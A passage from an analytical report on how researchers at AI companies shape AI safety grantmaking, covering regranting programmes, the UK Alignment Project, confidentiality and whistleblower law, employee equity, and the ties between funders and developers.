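The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week in 2023. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was high enough. In practice, often only one manager looked closely at an application, and the chair gave a second opinion. One former manager complained that people in this role had little time or support "but a fair amount of power".

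Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, was once a manager at the fund. The public record does not make clear whether any company researcher voted on the fund's grants in 2025 or 2026. A more recent project, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round in July 2026 with three part-time reviewers. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* named the reviewers, who worked for MATS, the research firm Arb and the startup Mechanize, not for AI developers.

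### Budgets of their own

Company researchers have the most direct power when a donor gives them a budget to spend. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023 and calls the budget holders "regrantors". For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and offered each regrantor at least $100,000. Regrantors can approach a project or pick one from the site. They decide alone and publish their reasons. Manifund then reviews the recommendation and sends the money, sometimes in less than a week.

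Only one of Manifund's first ten regrantors for 2025 worked for an AI developer. That was Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also received a budget. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Nanda made 22 grants worth about $450,000 and Perez made two worth $110,000. Together they directed more than a quarter of the $2 million Manifund paid out in that cycle.

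Their largest grants went to Forethought. Nanda invited it to apply and gave $200,000, and Perez gave $100,000, partly because its work had been a big influence on his own research. Three other regrantors added $65,000. Nanda and Perez may well have been right about Forethought's value, but these grants don't fit the usual argument for the programme, which is that well-connected experts find small projects that large funders miss. Manifund's own guidance was that large funders should already know about an organisation that had raised more than $1 million. Forethought had raised $5.2 million in the past year, and both Coefficient and Longview had endorsed it.

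A better example from Manifund is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Hubinger funded it first, and his endorsement led two others to add money, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a startup and estimates that their value has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, which is more than its regrantors have given away in total.

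This calculation measures what later funders were willing to pay, not what the research achieved. It is also partly circular, because Manifund believes the regrantors' public endorsements helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A company researcher's opinion can therefore influence funders who never asked for it, and a later funder may think several people reached the same conclusion independently when they were following Hubinger.

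Manifund also encourages grants to people the regrantor knows well. In its 2025 guidance, it said a grant from Hubinger to MATS would be less exciting than grants to his own trainees there, who had less money and were less visible. He would know better than almost anyone which trainees were good, but he would also have reason to favour them. Manifund relies on regrantors' personal knowledge, so a rule against funding acquaintances would exclude many of the grants it was set up to make.

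Manifund wants more company researchers as regrantors, and says that many of its best ones have worked at AI companies. The "lab employees" section of its 2026 wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, includes one person from Google DeepMind and five from Anthropic, though not all of them had agreed to take part. Because such people may now be rich, Manifund has asked them to pay for part of their own budgets. When researchers give away their own money, they are donors rather than advisers and can follow their own preferences. Manifund tested this arrangement with Leo Gao, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and had made ten grants of $10,000 by July 2026. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas and no incremental academic papers.

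### Mentors

At MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, mentors from companies and elsewhere generally choose their own trainees. This means they decide who gets several months of paid work in the field, and often what those trainees work on. The programme's funders, which have included Coefficient Giving, pay for the places without judging each candidate.

Nanda has been both a mentor and a regrantor. In May 2026 he gave $19,000 to a project listed as "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". (Subliminal learning is when a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output.) The project appears to be the work of his own trainees. If so, a company researcher chose the people and then funded their project. Manifund publishes the grant, but outsiders have no similar record of the candidates whom mentors turned down.

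### Lists of research directions

Companies also publish lists of research they would like others to do. In August 2026, Thinking Machines published one with its offer of research credits, under three headings: making models safer to release openly, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk. One suggestion was to train models to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them.

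A company can write such a list without a funder asking for it and without seeing any proposals. The first heading clearly suits Thinking Machines, which had just released two models whose weights anyone can download. But defensive skills that don't help attackers would be useful to everyone, and the company also invited proposals on other topics. The list most influences applicants who want the credits. It could influence more applicants if a foundation copied the topics into its own call for proposals, where applicants might not recognise them as a company's priorities.

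### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the best public example of AI developers, a government and outside experts contributing to the same grant programme. Its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

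The companies do not run the selection. In the first round, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, called Research Sponsors, judged more than 800 short applications on relevance, innovation, feasibility, likely practical use and the strength of the team, and applicants had to pass on all five. The sponsors then helped 101 shortlisted teams improve their proposals. Because a sponsor might become attached to a proposal after working on it for weeks, a separate panel assessed the final versions and a selection board made the decisions. The institute explained these steps in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It funded 60 projects.

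Companies have one possible way to influence individual grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each backer to review and score applications by its own criteria. The institute announced the winners without saying whether Anthropic or Amazon Web Services had done so. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the existing process, only pay for more projects that had already passed expert review. That claim is plausible for the first round, since applicants had chosen their topics months before OpenAI announced its grant. The money might have influenced a second round, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

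The project's seven expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which does not mention choosing grants among their tasks. The government went further in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describing the project as "led by" its advisory board. Sydney Levine is the only adviser the institute lists with a post at a developer, as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and her entry is marked "TBC". The list describes Zico Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and does not mention that he joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

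Academic advisers also have interests. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the adviser Yoshua Bengio, won one of the 60 grants, though he may have had no part in that decision.

The advisers' own fields are well represented in the programme, whose projects cover cryptography, the theory of computation and cognitive science, among other subjects. Two advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, are computer scientists who praised the programme's search for provable guarantees, and two others study the mind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also includes how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to. Redwood Research, whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is an adviser, specialises in this. The overlap doesn't prove that the advisers steered money towards their own subjects, because the institute may have picked the topics first and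 then found experts to match.

An adviser's influence over topics is harder to control than influence over a single grant, because recusal does little to address an adviser's belief in a whole field. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from when sponsors read the first applications, which is after it has published its priorities. But applicants can depart from a list of topics more easily than they can overcome a bad review. The institute "particularly" welcomed work on its priorities but accepted other proposals that fitted its objectives.

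### The argument over written scoring

Few private funders describe their selection process in as much detail. In a series of essays in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that this leads to bad decisions. He had run the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and closed when it ran out of money. Among the staff of five large funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with a research background, five with experience of political advocacy, and none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He thought these researchers were funding other researchers because such work was familiar to them, while good policy proposals had nobody to promote them.

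Green-Lowe also published his rejection letters. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", without giving scores or saying what would have been good enough. The foundation had published six criteria for such grants, and he could connect the letter to at most three. One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to having no inside knowledge of Washington and "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe thought funders could ignore expert advice as easily as defer to it, because nobody had to record what the experts said or why a grantmaker disagreed.

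He proposed a written scoring system that would give points for each criterion and let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why. He had an obvious interest, since these funders had rejected him. His complaint was also about policy grants and people who write research papers, wherever they work, so it does not show that funders rely too heavily on company researchers. A written record would still help answer that question by showing which opinions changed a score.

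Grantmakers raised several objections. One feared that applicants would game the scoring, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once liked the idea of measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but had concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe replied that a rough estimate was better than none, and that a careful scoring system could reward the quality of meetings as well as their number.

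One commenter objected on more practical grounds that very few qualified people want to make grants full time, though many will advise or work about ten hours a week. A fund spends as long checking a part-timer's judgement as a full-time employee's, but gets about a quarter of the work and often loses the person sooner. High salaries might help, but they tend to make people in the nonprofit world suspect self-dealing. The shortage of full-time grantmakers helps explain why funders turn to people with jobs elsewhere, including at AI developers.

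Green-Lowe suggested that experienced staff from ordinary foundations could examine budgets, management and targets full time, while part-time advisers answered the technical questions. Company researchers could still be among those advisers, but a full-time grantmaker would be better able to ask each of them the same questions and keep the answers. The Alignment Project already has published criteria and a full-time staff, but applicants who were not shortlisted received no individual feedback, so they could not tell which of the five criteria had led to their rejection.

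## What company researchers know and what they may say

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records whose contents outsiders had previously had to guess at. This made it easier to check how much more company researchers know than outsiders do.

### Inside records and outside guesses

Outsiders have long tried to estimate how much computing each company uses to train its models, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. California's main AI safety law sets its threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ of these operations. Many forecasts and policy proposals treat the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for how capable a model is.

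For Anthropic's models, the outside estimates were usually too high. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He acknowledged that companies usually keep this information secret because publishing it would help competitors. Anthropic had earlier corrected an outside writer, quoted by Willison (2025), saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

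A fact like this can change the value of a grant. For example, a nonprofit might want money to design a treaty under which inspectors would monitor large computing clusters. The treaty would do less good if people can train dangerous models on small ones. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, made this point within a day of Anthropic's disclosure, and noted that one such plan assumed algorithmic advances could safely be public as long as someone monitored every large cluster. A well-placed Anthropic researcher could have seen the problem months earlier. Another commenter cautioned that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

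OpenAI disclosed its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

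Outsiders had been arguing about whether pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was glad that a closed company had finally supplied evidence that it was still improving. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The belief that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled was roughly right in late 2025 but badly wrong a few months later. OpenAI's staff could see the change as it happened, while the public had to wait until November.

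The size of the change is less certain. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Company researchers also know about models that have not been released. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A funder planning a two-year grant that autumn would have wanted to know how strong the next models were.

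### How much AI research AI already does

Funders who want to know how much time is left often ask how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. The best evidence is inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists internal productivity measures, logs of code changes and analyses of how research gets done. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out, they may not capture how capable a model is within a company's own code and infrastructure.

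In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research "mixed". That was a fair reading of the public evidence, but OpenAI's loss curve turned sharply downwards that same month.

Interviews give outsiders some access to what company staff know. In a 2024 study, researchers described AI as partly automating time-consuming engineering work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers at leading companies and others who had published on self-improving AI. They disagreed about whether AI could improve itself in a rapid cycle, how soon this might start, and how dangerous it would be. A funder who asks only one such researcher may therefore get an unrepresentative answer.

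Companies can also survey their own staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests asking how many hours a week AI tools save on a task, or how far they could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic surveyed some of its staff about Claude Opus 4.5 using a question like the second.

These answers are still opinions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that company researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. Their bosses have the same incentives. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Altman on his goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

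Anthropic has since proposed more systematic measurements. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it conceded that the world can't see what is going on inside AI companies, and it published figures on the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. One widely repeated figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The figure means little unless readers know what counts as a task and what counts as leading it. A funder could usefully ask a company researcher which tasks Claude leads on their team and how often someone has to redo the work.

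Companies choose which figures to publish. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Which questions this knowledge answers

Company researchers know which methods fail on large models. They also know more than outsiders about what current models can do and how fast those models are improving. Even a few months' notice of this progress can be very useful to a funder deciding whether to spend now or save.

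Company researchers have inside knowledge only of their own employer. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he admits that Anthropic has no access to their training data. Many researchers also see only part of their own company's work, so someone who studies safety may know little about pretraining.

Even with complete data, researchers would still have to guess at a lot. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

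Company researchers' inside knowledge helps least with social effects, acceptable risk and policy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Its staff know better than anyone how many Claude models the change would affect. But whether the change is a good idea depends on what compliance costs, whether regulators can enforce the rule, and how much danger the public is willing to accept. Economists, lawyers and voters know at least as much about these questions.

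### Confidentiality and publication review

Company researchers may not be allowed to tell a funder the things that make their advice valuable. Their contracts typically forbid them to reveal confidential information, and these duties continue after they leave. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a company sue the person who reveals a trade secret and anyone who acquires it knowing that it came from a breach of confidence. A lawsuit against a foundation would be very unusual, but a foundation's lawyers would still prefer that grantmakers not ask for unpublished results.

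AI companies can define confidential information broadly. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said the company had accused him of leaking because he sent a document on safety preparations to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI disputed much of his account. If he was right, the company treated as confidential the kind of forecast that funders often ask company researchers for.

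Publication review affects funders less directly. When companies hold papers back, a funder's academic advisers work from an incomplete literature and can't tell which results are missing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back strategically important ones for six months. Later that year, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that it had become hard to publish rigorous research there. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Cunningham later joined METR and contributed to the analysis of OpenAI's loss data.

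Company researchers can still comment on published work, draw on their general experience and give opinions, but a funder often gets the opinion without the evidence for it. Suppose a researcher's team has privately found that a way of training probes fails on large models. The researcher can tell a grantmaker "I wouldn't fund this" but can't describe the experiment. Someone who had a vague hunch or disliked the applicant could say the same thing. It would help the grantmaker to ask whether the opinion rests on something the researcher can't share, though even a yes might reveal too much.

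### Non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

Confidentiality terms protect information. Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism, even when everything in it is public.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

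A funder who consulted former OpenAI staff before then could easily have been misled. Someone bound by the agreement might have praised the company's safety work sincerely or because the agreement forbade criticism, and couldn't have told the funder which.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, which McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company would stop including them and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

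In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All but two came from OpenAI, and several stayed anonymous. They asked companies to promise four things:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had earned.
2. Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
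3. Staff could also raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The second promise comes closest to covering a conversation with a funder, but the signatories had in mind an organisation that receives formal reports. A foundation asking for advice about grants might not qualify. The letter had no legal force, so its effect depended on what companies chose to adopt.

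### Securities law

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares.

Once a company is listed, US law restricts how people use nonpublic information that a reasonable investor would consider important. News of an unreleased model that is much better than anything on sale may well qualify. A researcher who passes on such information for personal benefit can be liable if the listener trades on it, and courts have counted giving the information to a friend who trades as a personal benefit. A foundation that owns no AI shares and never trades has little to worry about, but some AI safety donors have invested in AI companies. A grantmaker who works for such a donor and hears about a coming model might have to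 keep the news from whoever manages the donor's investments.

The law doesn't stop researchers from discussing whether an interpretability method is sound. But company lawyers are likely to tell staff to say less to everyone, and cautious employees will avoid a topic rather than ask whether they may discuss it.

A stock market listing also makes some information public. Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks, and its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such statements are usually too general to help funders choose between two research proposals.

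### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws can override contracts and protect people from retaliation, but only for certain kinds of reports to certain recipients:

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Employees of the largest-scale developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power to act |
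| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of law | Public authorities, or someone in the company with power to act |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected securities violations and some kinds of fraud | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Possible securities violations | The commission |
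| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Internal channels, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |

SB 53 is the law most directly relevant to AI safety. It bars covered developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports, and it requires the larger ones to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report. But it covers only some employees. A specialist in dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher who noticed the same problem might not. That researcher would have to rely on the older California law, which generally protects only reports of suspected legal violations.

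SB 53's computing threshold creates another gap. The law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that an efficient company could build very capable models and stay below the threshold. That company's staff would then lack the law's protection, no matter how dangerous the models were. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the Hugging Face breach already fell outside regulation because of reliance on the threshold.

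Federal law mainly protects people who report fraud and other offences. An employee could report a company for misleading investors about its safety testing, but a report about a dangerous practice that breaks no law is harder to bring under these protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect reports about dangers from AI more broadly.

The EU directive is broader and can protect someone who goes public. It generally does so only if an earlier report led to no adequate action, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. It is unclear how much this would help a researcher in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed them under an American contract.

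None of these laws is designed to protect a private talk with a foundation, because a grantmaker is neither a regulator nor a supervisor and a confidential conversation is not a public disclosure. A researcher who reveals a secret to improve a grant decision is in roughly the same legal position as one who tells a friend. The laws matter more when a funder hears something alarming, because the funder can suggest that the researcher talk to a lawyer and then to the attorney general.

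### Current and former employees

Funders can also ask people who have left the companies. Former employees no longer have to please a boss there, but they still have confidentiality duties, and their knowledge goes out of date.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, is the best-known recent example. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune's headline put his time at Anthropic at three years, but that was his total at both companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

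Coxon had more credibility than most because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He had also worked on pretraining while it was improving unusually fast. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. A funder should treat this worry as a well-informed judgement about incentives, not as evidence that Anthropic had already skipped a safety step.

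Hubinger, a current employee who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was at least as blunt as Coxon. He replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His statement about the plan is more useful to a funder than anything specific that Coxon said about Anthropic, because Hubinger is in charge of the work and outside research might help with the missing plan.

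Other employees may not be able to speak as freely as Hubinger. He is senior, and his view broadly fits what Anthropic says in public about the dangers of AI. A junior researcher who wanted to say that a particular safety test was badly run would be taking a bigger risk. Former employees are most useful on such sensitive subjects. They can describe, at least in general terms, how a company makes decisions, whether safety teams get the computing power they need, and what happens to people who object. These things probably change more slowly than the models do.

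Former employees are also unrepresentative, since people satisfied with a company's safety work are less likely to leave over it. After leaving, they acquire new interests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, and Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, whose reputation depends partly on its forecasts of rapid progress. A grantmaker should ask former employees when they left, what they worked on and what they have done since.

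## Pay, careers and personal ties

Company researchers who are free to speak may still have personal reasons to prefer one answer to another. The most obvious is money, and Anthropic's stock market listing has made that interest easier to measure.

### Equity

Anthropic employees' options and restricted stock units (shares promised to employees who stay long enough) were worth about $232.5 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. Many researchers probably have much less, since early employees tend to hold far more than recent ones.

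The average award covers roughly 530,000 shares, so its holder loses about half a million dollars for every dollar the share price falls. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed that week at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That drop cut the average award's value by about $12 million.

Owning shares in an AI company plausibly biases advisers by making some conclusions painful. Someone with $40 million in Anthropic shares has a strong reason to hope that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, and that nobody needs to stop it. Few advisers can be deliberately favoring grants that would raise the value of their shares, because a single grant will almost never move the share price.

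Employees who want to avoid this conflict can't easily sell their shares. Anthropic's insiders signed lock-up agreements that bar them from selling for a time after the listing. On the first day, directors, staff, former staff and consultants, other than the founders, could sell a combined maximum of 315 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported a cap of 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. More shares become eligible on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest over the following year. The restricted stock units had not vested by the listing date, so anyone who resigned then would have lost them.

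Researchers at Google DeepMind, by contrast, hold shares in Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from advertising and cloud computing, so a law that badly hurt Anthropic might barely affect them financially.

People disagree about how much equity affects judgement. In the comments on Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee with equity wrote that the equity had hardly any effect on their decisions, even when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought they were biased more by their social circle, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders, who would include a funder asking them for advice, had no particular reason to believe their claim.

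Anthropic itself sees some value in people without a financial stake. It says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" can elect most of the company's board. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Researchers who plan to give the money away still have a conflict of interest. Someone who hopes to fund malaria nets or safety research with Anthropic shares has an unselfish reason to want their price to rise, and Anthropic strengthens that reason by matching some employees' donations.

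### Careers and research programmes

Researchers without equity would still want to keep their jobs and be promoted. Carlsmith points out that a cash salary can also discourage people from making trouble. These incentives push researchers towards the beliefs of their managers and colleagues, and one team may believe the danger is extreme while another believes it is manageable.

The prospect of a job at an AI company can also influence people who don't work at one. One commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. An academic, independent expert or funder's employee who hopes for such an offer may hesitate to criticise Anthropic's work in a grant review. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people rarely admit to it and most reviews are private.

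Researchers also become attached to methods they helped develop. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people rate highly. If a nonprofit wanted money to show that this method teaches models to hide bad behaviour, Christiano would understand the proposal better than almost anyone, but he would also be judging his own work. He would have the same difficulty at a university, as he did when he reviewed MIRI's agenda while at Berkeley.

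### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can have unrepresentative views even if working there changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 safety researchers are split evenly over whether it is reckless to build the most powerful AI systems. If half of those who think it acceptable take company jobs, but only a tenth of those who think it reckless do, the companies will employ 25 who think it acceptable and five who think it reckless. A funder who polled only company staff would find that five in six think it acceptable, compared with half of all the researchers.

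Anthropic's early recruitment worked somewhat like this, but it selected people who were worried about AI. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. These people tended to believe that AI was very dangerous but that a careful company should build it anyway. Those who held only the first belief had less reason to join or stay. Coxon, who resigned in September, was among more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices when its shares began trading.

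Anthropic's early employees may give a funder higher estimates of risk than the average machine learning researcher would. Their advice is more likely to be slanted on whether safety researchers should work at AI companies or a funder should support campaigns to stop AI development. As with any shared outlook, disclosure won't reveal this slant.

Later recruits, such as those who joined just before the listing, may differ from people who joined in 2021, when Anthropic had no product. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people.

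### When alarm is good for business

A funder can't correct for all this by raising every risk estimate that comes from a company. Safety teams get staff and computing power from bosses who take danger seriously, so they benefit when the danger looks large. Academics and nonprofits that depend on safety grants also benefit. Warnings can also make a company's product seem powerful. A commenter on Carlsmith's post said that outsiders very commonly dismiss companies' talk of extinction as marketing.

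Regulation can also help a company. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It is often unclear, though, which policies would help a given company. Anthropic's proposal to lower the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller competitors, but would probably also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law.

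A company has more reason to sound reassuring when it addresses investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophic risks, but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot".

Individual researchers may adjust what they say for strategic reasons too. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's warnings about misalignment are unusually credible because it is an industry leader, and that it should therefore use its "crying danger" points wisely. A researcher who agreed might sound calmer in public than they were. A funder would do better to ask privately for a probability than to infer one from public statements.

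### From funders to companies

The funder and the companies have also exchanged people. Four of them have had particularly close ties to both:

| Person | Role at Open Philanthropy | Later role | Tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder and longtime head | Carnegie Endowment, then Anthropic | Married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president |
| Joe Carlsmith | Led research on the foundation's main beliefs about AI | Anthropic, from November 2025 | Employee, with equity if he stays long enough |
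| Jacob Trefethen | Oversaw grants for health research | OpenAI Foundation | Works for a funder with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser | OpenAI, a nonprofit, the US government, then the OpenAI Foundation's board | Helps oversee safety at OpenAI |

Karnofsky first left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to continue work he had been doing for about a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. By then he had largely stopped making grants, and he worried that people were unsure how much he still influenced grant decisions, especially given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board at first.

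His wife did not plan to sell all her Anthropic shares, partly because they carried important voting rights, and he said he could not claim to be impartial even if she sold them all. He also said that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of her shares. If he is right about that, financial interest can't explain his advice, though friendship and loyalty still might.

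In 2016, Karnofsky admitted that outsiders had little reason to trust a forecast based on his friends' opinions. Carlsmith's team later tried to solve this problem by publishing its reasoning on AI in enough detail that a thoughtful reader "who didn't trust our staff or advisors" could follow it and find mistakes. Anyone can still check those reports, but now that Carlsmith has left, the foundation can no longer rely on him to examine a company's claims from outside.

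Trefethen's move probably matters less for AI safety grants, because his field was health. But a Coefficient grantmaker who calls a developer or its foundation may now reach a former colleague or boss. Such a call is easy to make and probably more candid than a formal review, but the grantmaker may find the answer harder to doubt.

Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps his connection to OpenAI from influencing the evaluations, but the center loses the help of one of the people best qualified to work on them. The foundation announced no similar arrangement for its grants to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano founded, though it may well have one.

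### Carlsmith's argument for joining

Carlsmith joined a company that he thinks has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. His argument is roughly this:

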